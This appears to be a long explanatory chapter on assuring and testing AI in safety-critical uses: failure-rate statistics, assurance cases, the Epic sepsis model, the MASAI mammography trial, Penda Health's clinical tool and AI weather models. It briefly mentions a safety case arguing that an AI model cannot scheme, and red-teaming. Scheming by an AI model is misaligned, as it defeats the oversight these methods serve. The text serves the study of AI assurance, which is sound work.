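Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

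p ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 cases without a failure, a tester can therefore claim a failure rate below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so a tester would need roughly 475 cases to claim a rate below 1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that test results support a claim about failure rate only if testers draw the cases at random from the mix the system will meet in use, judge every result correctly, and have reason to think the future will resemble the past. Three hundred consecutive dry hours would not meet these conditions. Testing alone also cannot support very strong claims. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the level aviation expects for catastrophic failures, would take more than 100,000 years. Aircraft makers support such claims by also understanding their designs in detail, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible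 for machine learning at present. They recommend putting simpler, better-understood systems around the AI to catch its errors. For example, the county could keep a plain alarm that sounds when the river passes a set height, whatever the tool predicts.

Rare events need their own samples, because even ten thousand correct forecasts for dry days would not show how well the tool catches floods. To claim that it catches at least 95% of them, the county would need about 60 floods without a miss. If the river floods every five years, that would take 300 years of records. A 40-year record would contain about eight floods, and even if the tool caught all eight, it might still miss up to 31% of floods in the long run. The 31% comes from the exact formula, because 3 / n is too rough for so few cases.

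The same problem arises with subgroups of patients. If 0.6% of screened women have cancer, finding 300 cancers requires screening 50,000 women. If 5% of these women belong to a minority group, about 15 of the cancers will be in that group. A tool that found all 15 might still miss as many as 18% of the group's cancers, and collecting 300 cases from the group through ordinary screening would require screening a million women. Developers can instead deliberately gather past cancer cases from the group, which gives a usable estimate of sensitivity but not of predictive value.

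The 3 / n rule also applies only to tests with no errors, and most diagnostic tools make some. The mammogram tool that found 51 of 60 cancers has a sensitivity of 85%, with a margin of about 9 percentage points either side. With ten times as many cancers, the margin would fall to about 3 points. A pass mark should therefore apply to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. Requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to be at least 80% is much stricter than requiring a measured sensitivity of at least 80%, and a tool tested in a small study will rarely pass by luck.

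### Claim, argument and evidence

Numbers like these still need an explanation of why they matter. As Cockburn (2026) writes in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, "Testing alone is not an argument." An assurance case adds the argument, which connects the evidence to a claim. The claim is a statement about the system, such as "the tool warns of floods at least as often as managers do now". The evidence is a set of observations, such as results from running the tool on past storms. The argument gives the reasons for thinking that past storms are a fair guide to the next one. Engineers often draw the assurance case as a tree of boxes in a format called Goal Structuring Notation, but a page of indented text is enough for a small system. England's health service already requires written safety cases for its software.

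*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as a worked example. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and Hawkins first specifies which pump, what counts as routine use and what counts as adequately safe. The claims below it address each hazard in the log: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The writer of the case must then look for weaknesses in this level before writing the next. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, a hazard missing from the log, so the writer adds it. Users might also ignore the instructions. The design cannot rule this out, so training and audits are needed once the pump is in use.

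Hawkins separates claims about the system's risks from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the qualifications of the people who wrote the hazard log. When authors mix the two, readers struggle to find the main argument.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages, shown here for a mammogram reader:

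1. Scoping. The team works out which of the whole system's safety requirements the AI has to meet. This depends on the clinical pathway, and especially on how closely a clinician checks each output.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns those requirements into measurable ones, such as true-positive and false-positive rates. It also covers robustness, for example to differences between X-ray machines.
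3. Data management. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a kidney-injury model whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from men. Labels matter too: in one study of retinal images, a model's errors fell by 30% when specialists settled their disagreements by adjudication instead of a majority vote.
4. Model learning. Developers build candidate models, test them on data held back from training, choose one and record why.
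5. Model verification, in the engineers' sense. Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers try to break the model with data that the developers have never seen. A developer who knows which images caused failures can train the model to pass on those images without curing the underlying fault.
6. Deployment. The team tests the AI inside the real system, predicts what errors it will make and designs the system to tolerate them. One option is a silent trial, in which the AI runs on live data while nobody acts on its output.

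Each stage produces documents and a piece of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, counts 34 items of evidence in the full process, which is a lot for a county or a small hospital. A deployer that buys a finished product cannot carry out stages 3 and 4, but it can ask to see the developer's records for them. It can do much of stages 1, 2 and 6 itself, and assemble its own hidden test data for stage 5.

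AMLAS does not define an acceptable level of risk, so the team has to decide that beforehand. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error.

### What the BIG argument adds for general-purpose AI

AMLAS starts from a model's intended use, so it is hard to apply to a model that can summarise a phone call, write software and discuss chest pain. The BIG argument (for balanced, integrated and grounded) puts AMLAS inside a larger structure. An ethical argument at the top covers who gains from the system and who bears its risks. The argument below it covers the whole system, including the people who operate it. This system argument rests on arguments about the AI models, which use AMLAS for models built for one purpose and a separate module for general-purpose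 ones.

In the general-purpose module, the author takes each worrying capability of the model and argues either that it cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The evidence comes from evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. An optional link connects this module to a purpose-specific argument.

If an ambulance service uses a large language model to summarise emergency calls, the dispatcher needs to know whether the summaries leave out addresses or invent symptoms. Only tests on emergency calls can show that. The model's developer might also show that it resists attempts to extract dangerous information, which is useful but does not tell the dispatcher whether the summaries are accurate. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not yet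 had independent scrutiny. For now, an ambulance service should probably give most weight to tests of the finished system as the service will use it.

### A short case for the flood tool

The county's case might have this top claim: when the duty manager uses the tool to decide on evacuating Riverside, residents face no more risk from river floods than they do now, at an acceptable cost in false alarms. Four claims support it:

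- The tool warns of at least as many floods as managers do, and early enough to evacuate. Evidence: on 40 years of records, with a 10% threshold, the tool warned of all eight floods. Managers evacuated in time for six.
- The extra warnings are worth the extra false alarms. Evidence: on the same records the tool gave 18 false alarms and managers gave 9.
- If the tool fails, the manager will notice and return to the old procedure. Evidence: a drill with a gauge disconnected.
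- Managers understand the probabilities and act on them. Evidence: training records and an exercise.

The second claim looks strong on cost. Acting on all 26 of the tool's warnings would have cost $52 million. The managers' 15 evacuations cost $30 million and their two missed floods another $40 million, or $70 million in all.

A reviewer would probably begin with the eight floods. The tool and the managers differed on only two of them, and if they were equally good, the tool would be right on both a quarter of the time. The reviewer would then ask whether the developer trained the tool on the same 40 years, which would make the result nearly worthless. The reviewer would also check whether the test used the rain that fell, because on the night the tool would have had only a forecast. If the county has since built housing upstream, water may now reach the river faster than it did in most of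 the record.

Hawkins would call these undercutting challenges because they break the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebuttal is evidence against the claim itself, such as a report that the same tool missed a flood in a neighbouring county.

The cost comparison could also change, because it leaves out the trust lost through false alarms. If each false alarm does $2 million of further harm, the tool and the managers would each cost $88 million. The county would then do better to raise the threshold to 20%. At that threshold, on these records, the tool would miss three floods but give only one false alarm, for a total cost of $74 million.

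Reviewers can also write a counter-case, the best argument that the system is unsafe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends this to offset the bias of the people who wrote the safety case. The external reviewers found, among other things, that DeepMind's case was unclear about which decision it supported and made weak assumptions about human oversight. The county's fourth claim also makes a weak assumption about human oversight, since a daytime exercise is poor evidence of what a tired manager will do at three in the morning.

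The county can keep the tool, but it should make a weaker claim about it. It could let the tool add warnings but never cancel one, so that managers still evacuate whenever the old procedure requires it. The tool then cannot cause more missed floods, provided that managers keep watching the river as carefully as before. The county would need evidence that they do, because automation bias could make them less careful. It would also have to decide whether the number of false alarms is acceptable. On the same records there would be between 18 and 27, depending on how many the tool and the managers have in common.

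### Confirmation bias and paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, recalls its findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The RAF had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write it, and few there knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks without proper closure or mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

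Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). As Hawkins summarises them, people who presume a system is safe look for evidence that it is, often write the case after the design is finished, and treat the document as the goal. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of confirmation bias. AI developers have many opportunities to introduce this bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer that tests for a dangerous ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it.

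*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* reports that Leveson has also pointed to much higher accident rates in some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil. This is weak evidence against safety cases, because industries that are already dangerous are more likely to adopt them. Britain, for example, brought them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988.

Leveson's alternative is a prescribed process. In a message to an engineers' mailing list, she argued that following set steps involves no choice about which evidence to show the regulator, and so leaves no room for confirmation bias (Leveson, 2014). This is an advantage where good steps exist, as they do for much of aviation. For an AI flood tool, somebody would first have to develop the steps, and a hazard can be missing from a prescribed process as well as from a safety argument.

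In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the method but call the evidence for its value poor, adding that few safety activities of any kind have been shown to be worth their cost. They accept that confirmation bias is a serious concern, but reject the criticism that safety cases are written only at the end of development. That criticism often holds in AI, however. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that safety cases for the most advanced models are mostly attempts to justify a finished system at release, when it is too late to influence the design.

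Haddon-Cave still thinks safety cases are invaluable when people use them properly. He wants them short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. Hawkins's remedy is to make authors challenge every claim as they write, and then have the case reviewed independently. These remedies are sensible, but nobody has shown how well they work.

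The county's safety case should be a few pages long, written with the managers who will order the evacuations and challenged by somebody who gains nothing from the purchase. It should also list what changed as a result, such as the threshold, the backup alarm or the night-time procedure, because a case that changed nothing was probably only a formality.

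## Testing a diagnostic system before patients depend on it

Once a hospital has set pass marks for a diagnostic tool, it needs evidence that the tool meets them. Researchers often order the tests so that each usually costs more than the last and comes closer to showing whether patients end up healthier. The local check comes last because a hospital does it just before relying on the tool.

| Test | What happens | What it cannot show |
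|---|---|---|
| Retrospective external validation | The tool reads past cases from places or times that played no part in its development | Whether clinicians would have acted on its output |
| Reader study | Clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without the tool | How they work on an ordinary day |
| Silent trial | The tool runs on live data while nobody acts on its output | Whether its output would improve care |
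| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Chance decides who gets the tool, and researchers compare what happens to patients | Whether the result holds for other patients, equipment or software |
| Local check | A new site tests the tool on its own patients | Usually, how well it catches rare conditions, because one site has few cases |

Tests on past data are quick because researchers already know the outcomes. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later had interval cancers. This kind of test can show whether software marks the right spot on a scan that radiologists passed as normal, but it can't measure false alarms because every woman in it had cancer. Google's test on 115,973 women included healthy women, so it could measure both missed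 cancers and false alarms. Neither test could show whether a radiologist who saw the AI's output would have recalled the woman.

Reader studies test how radiologists perform when they use the AI. For example, 12 radiologists might each read 200 mammograms twice, once with AI and once without, several weeks apart. To save time, half of the images might show cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in real screening. Radiologists who expect cancer in half the images may look harder, and no patient suffers if they miss one. Reader studies are therefore an inexpensive way to find out whether a display confuses people, but they poorly predict how many cancers a screening service will find.

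### How the Epic sepsis model failed external validation

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at Michigan Medicine then tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the threshold they examined, the model caught a third of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) recount in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

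Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis, which was by using billing codes to decide which patients had it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers calls this definition imprecise but accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by relying on that suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

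Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed these criticisms and which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It beat the first version at all four, but its performance varied a great deal:

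| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Area under the ROC curve | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the largest area under the curve, but its flags were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer there. The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

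The second version still gives many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the health system, to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeated alerts for the same patient, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools scored lower in outside tests than Epic had reported. Epic replied, according to TechTarget, that most of those tests used its first-generation models. That is a fair reply for hospitals that have switched, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

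### What a silent trial adds

The hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied were already acting on the alerts, which makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if organ failure occurred around the time that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

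Dutta and colleagues did run a silent trial. For more than five months in 2024, the second version scored every adult patient at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, every 15 minutes. The scores went into the patient record, but clinicians could not see them. The team had trained the model on patients from the same hospitals the year before. For the trial, the researchers compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis over 198,494 visits.

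The results depended on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 1.2% of visits involved sepsis and the area under the curve was 0.94. Under the definition used for public health surveillance, 2.0% of visits involved sepsis and the area was 0.85. The model, patients and scores were the same in both cases, so a pass mark for a sepsis tool means little unless the definition is stated.

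The trial also showed how much work the alerts would create. At a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of all visits. It caught 82% of sepsis cases under the definition used to train it, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but only about one in nine flagged visits involved sepsis. Before turning on the alerts, a hospital can use such figures to decide whether it has enough nurses to respond.

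Silent trials cannot show whether patients would benefit. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's model improved outcomes. That study compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. The alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care had not improved.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether a tool improves care. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The women attended routine screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022 and were included unless they opted out.

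*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the AI, Transpara, marked suspicious areas on mammograms that it scored 8 or more out of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial tested the software together with these instructions, so a clinic that changes the instructions cannot assume it will get the same results.

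The AI failed to process 342 mammograms, which were then read in the usual way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, because software failures are part of using AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

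Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings, and they recalled only seven more healthy women. This is unusually strong evidence for a diagnostic tool.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are often more aggressive than those found at screening. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to the usual method, meaning worse by no more than a set margin of 20%. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening passed because the interval's upper limit, 1.18, is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

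ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced these cancers by 12%. That is too strong, because the difference is well within what chance could produce. The results are compatible with a fall of 35% or a rise of 18%. They do show that halving most of the reading is unlikely to have made screening much worse.

The benefit of the extra detections is also unclear. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the other 65 therefore probably have counterparts in the comparison group that nobody has found yet. Finding such cancers early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated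 unnecessarily. It is reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. The benefit should be clearer after the next screening round, when the comparison group's undetected cancers should start to appear.

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or record the women's ethnicity. It used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and the radiologists were mostly experienced. Most of the women are screened every 18 to 24 months, so the interval cancer rates may not apply in the UK, where the gap is three years. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results are not evidence for letting AI read any of them alone.

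### Checking the tool at each new site

A clinic that buys Transpara because of the MASAI trial still has to check that the software works on its own mammograms. In the trial, the developer had calibrated the software to put about a tenth of mammograms in each score group. On another make of X-ray machine, a fifth of mammograms might score 10, which would double the number that need a second reader. If only a twentieth scored 10, some mammograms showing cancer would have one reader instead of two.

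A clinic can discover this with a short silent trial, without waiting to learn who has cancer. Out of 2,000 mammograms, about 200 should score 10, so a count of 400 would be a clear warning. The clinic can also check how often the software fails to process images, which happened 0.6% of the time in MASAI. Sensitivity takes much longer to check, because 2,000 women would have only about 12 cancers. To measure it, the clinic could run the software on stored mammograms from women with known cancers, or pool results with other clinics.

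### Why exam scores do not establish clinical safety

Language models should be considered separately because they can answer almost any question, and developers often advertise their scores on medical exams. A high score shows that a model has a lot of medical knowledge, but not that a clinic can use it safely.

An exam question gives candidates the facts they need, chosen by somebody who knows the answer. A patient may say only that she feels tired and not think to mention a new drug or a black stool. Much of a clinician's skill is working out what to ask next, which a multiple-choice exam does not test.

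Exams also count all errors equally, so a model that misses meningitis can score as well as one that misses obscure syndromes. Some of the questions may have been in the training data, in which case the score partly measures memorisation.

In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), FDA warns that a generative model can make up facts that look genuine, and that a busy clinician may not notice. An exam taken by the model alone cannot measure how often a clinician would catch these errors.

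### Penda Health's two studies

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers, who are not doctors, see patients on their own. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit and shows traffic-light warnings about possible mistakes. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda had previously tried reminders based on fixed rules, which could not cover the variety of patients, and then a language model assistant. It had to redesign that assistant to step in at important moments without showing so many alerts that staff would ignore them.

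In the first study, published in July 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it (Shroff (2025), in *Kenya’s AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters*). These results are promising, but fewer errors may not mean that many more patients get better, because many patients in primary care recover even after a wrong diagnosis.

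A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), reports patient outcomes from a trial at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the record system with or without AI, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI.

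After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI helped patients, but a worthwhile benefit remains possible. Notes and treatment plans were better with AI, ReachMD reports.

Reviewers judged that the AI had caused none of the serious adverse events. By the 3 / n rule, zero AI-caused events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. The real limit is somewhat higher, because patients who see the same clinician are not independent cases. So the trial is good evidence that the tool does not often cause serious harm, but it was too small to rule out rare cases.

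Fourteen days is also a short time. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits the tool with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Missing the defect might have done great harm, but perhaps not within two weeks. It would take a longer study to show whether such catches are common.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much stronger. One of them might give better advice, but that would help a patient only if the clinician followed the advice and the patient would otherwise have got worse. Penda would need another trial to find out whether a newer model improves patient outcomes.

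### FDA's proposed competency assessment

In the discussion paper where it proposes rating generative AI devices on two axes, FDA also suggests testing them with a "competency" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. This would replace the usual tests on a representative sample of inputs.

The assessment would have two stages. The first, benchmarking without patients, would test the device's medical knowledge, safety, communication and performance on unfamiliar cases, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The second, clinical confirmation, would evaluate the device in real or simulated care, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For example, a chatbot for chest pain might first answer thousands of scripted cases and then advise real patients while a doctor checks each reply.

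The FDA would test the finished product, not just the general-purpose model inside it (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This is sensible because the developer's instructions, the link to patient records and the screen design can all introduce errors. Testing the whole product would also stop a company from relying on the underlying model's exam scores.

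Lenz objects that the two stages largely restate verification and validation, which device makers already do, and that the proposal does not specify how many cases a developer would need. The second objection is more serious, because a chatbot that discusses hundreds of conditions could perform well on average and still be dangerous for one of them, and a developer cannot run a large study for each. According to Covington, the FDA says the amount of evidence could depend on the device's risk.

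The comparison with doctors also has limits. A doctor who can answer hard questions can nearly always answer easy ones, so an exam that covers a small part of medicine is still evidence about the rest. Language models are less consistent, and may explain a rare disease correctly but get a simple dose wrong. Doctors also spend years under supervision after their exams, while colleagues see how they handle real patients. The second stage of the assessment could serve the same purpose if it involved real patients and measured harm, but it might amount to another exam if simulated care were enough.

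### The evidence behind authorised devices

Many AI devices on the US market have not been through the later tests on the ladder. According to Medical Device Network, FDA acknowledges that developers evaluate many of them mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave in practice. This is expected for devices that reach the market by the 510(k) route. A hospital should therefore read FDA's public summary for a device, which usually describes the testing, before assuming that the device was tested with patients.

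It is hard to tell from recall rates whether devices without clinical testing are less safe. A widely used device has more users to notice its faults, so it may be recalled more often than a worse device that few hospitals own. Obvious faults, such as software that crashes or measures a tumour wrongly, are also more likely to lead to a recall. A tool that misses one cancer in five may never be recalled, because the hospital does not know which of the tool's negative results were wrong. A fair comparison would have to account for how long each device has been on sale, how many patients it has been used on and what kind of fault led to the recall.

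### When lighter evidence is enough

Not every tool should have to go through a trial like MASAI, which needed more than 100,000 women and took nearly five years from the first enrolment to the main result. For a program that only reminds doctors to record allergies, an external validation and a few weeks of silent running would probably be enough, because doctors can see at once when it is wrong and ignore it. Some products get less scrutiny than that. In 2024 the glucose sensor company Dexcom added generative AI that gives users wellness advice, and the company told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need a submission to the FDA.

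The case for requiring less evidence is harder to judge where care is scarce. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* notes that sub-Saharan Africa has the most severe shortage of health workers, and argues that language models could give isolated staff specialist-level advice. If a clinic has nobody who can read an X-ray, the tool should be compared with leaving the X-ray unread, and one that would be inadequate in Stockholm could still save lives at that clinic. Waiting five years for better evidence would also lead to deaths.

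But errors can do more harm in such a clinic, because there may be no second clinician to catch them. A false alarm might send a patient on a day's journey to an overloaded specialist. Gathering good evidence need not take long. Penda enrolled its 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, in ordinary clinics. A health ministry that cannot supply every clinic with a tool at once could choose the first ones by lottery and compare their patients with those at the clinics still waiting. This would give it a randomised trial without delaying the rollout.

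## Testing an AI weather model before forecasters depend on it

A weather service can test an AI model much faster than a hospital can test an AI that reads mammograms, but the results can still mislead. Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model predicts dangerous weather, and the data that most studies treat as the actual weather come partly from a physics-based model.

### How the models learn

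Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model, which fills in where there were no measurements. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF trained AIFS Single, the version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System that gives one forecast at a time. The model predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. Training adjusted the model to reduce the squared error between its predictions and ERA5, using data from 1979 to 2022.

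For longer forecasts, the model takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and errors can build up. ECMWF therefore trained the model further on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days, this time using its operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. An analysis is a forecasting centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, made from recent observations and a short physics-based forecast. AIFS can produce a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, but it also starts each live forecast from an analysis, so it still depends on the physics-based system.

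### Held-out years, analyses and weather stations

Testing usually begins with past data because this takes few resources. The testers score the model on years outside its training data, first against analyses and then against weather station observations. They then evaluate extremes separately, study individual storms, and run the model daily alongside the physics-based model.

Developers should hold out whole years of data for testing. The weather on consecutive days is so similar that a model trained on Monday and Wednesday could do well on Tuesday without being good at forecasting. ECMWF held out 2023 to test AIFS Single. But one year is a small sample of the atmosphere's slower changes, and Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, advise caution about any conclusion based on one or a few years.

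A held-out year also loses its value if a developer tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on it. One remedy is to collect forecasts before the weather happens. ECMWF does this in its AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams submit forecasts every week for three to four weeks ahead. In the first two 13-week rounds, 42 teams entered 74 models and found it hard to beat a forecast based only on the normal climate, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026).

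Analyses are convenient because they have a value for every point on the globe, but they disagree with one another, especially about extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted the cases in 2022 when the temperature at a point on land broke the local record. ERA5 had 622,799 and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

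The choice of which dataset to treat as the truth can reverse a ranking. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting points to express uncertainty. With ERA5 as the truth, all four had better temperature scores than the ensemble. With the operational analysis as the truth, three of them scored 43% to 61% worse than the ensemble two days ahead. The fourth, which its developers had trained partly on that analysis, scored 31% better.

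Readers of a developer's scores should therefore ask which reference the developer used. Weather stations provide a useful third reference, but they are sparse in some regions, and a station on a ridge may not represent the area around it.

### What the main scores measure

Root mean square error, introduced in the first section, gives large errors extra weight. Anomaly correlation measures whether the forecast departs from normal when the weather does, and in the same direction.

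Anomaly correlation cannot detect forecasts whose departures from normal are consistently too small, so ECMWF also tracks how much its forecasts vary. For example, if the normal temperature is 20 °C and a model forecasts 22, 19, 21 and 18 °C for four days that turn out to be 24, 18, 22 and 16 °C, its errors are −2, +1, −1 and +2 °C, and its root mean square error is 1.6 °C. The observed departures from normal are +4, −2, +2 and −4 °C, and the forecast departures are +2, −1, +1 and −2 °C. Multiplying each observed departure by the forecast departure for the same day and adding the results gives 20. The anomaly correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(40 × 10), which is also 20. The model therefore gets the highest possible score, 1, even though it forecast only half of every departure.

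The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for forecasts that give probabilities. For every temperature z, it takes the forecast probability F(z) that the temperature will be z or lower, and compares it with what happened. If y is the observed temperature, the right answer is 0 for every z below y and 1 for the rest. The score adds up the squared differences:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

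Suppose the four members of an ensemble forecast 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C, and the temperature reaches 42 °C. For any value between 36 and 38 °C, the ensemble gives a probability of ¼ that the temperature will stay below it. The right answer is 0, so this range adds (¼)² × 2 = 0.125. The next two degrees add (½)² × 2 = 0.5, and the last two add (¾)² × 2 = 1.125. The total, 1.75 °C, is the ensemble's CRPS, and lower is better. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 39 °C, the ensemble's average, scores 3 °C.

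### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

Suppose that 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C are equally likely, and that nobody could narrow the possibilities further. A model that must give one number and always gives 39 °C will be wrong by 3, 1, 1 or 3 °C, for an average squared error of 5. A model that picks one of the four temperatures at random has an average squared error of 10. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards forecasting 39 °C, which never happens, and away from forecasting 42 °C, even though it happens a quarter of the time.

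If a model forecasts a sharp storm 100 km from where it strikes, squared error counts the mistake twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it hit. A forecast of light rain across the whole area gets a better score but is less useful to a flood forecaster.

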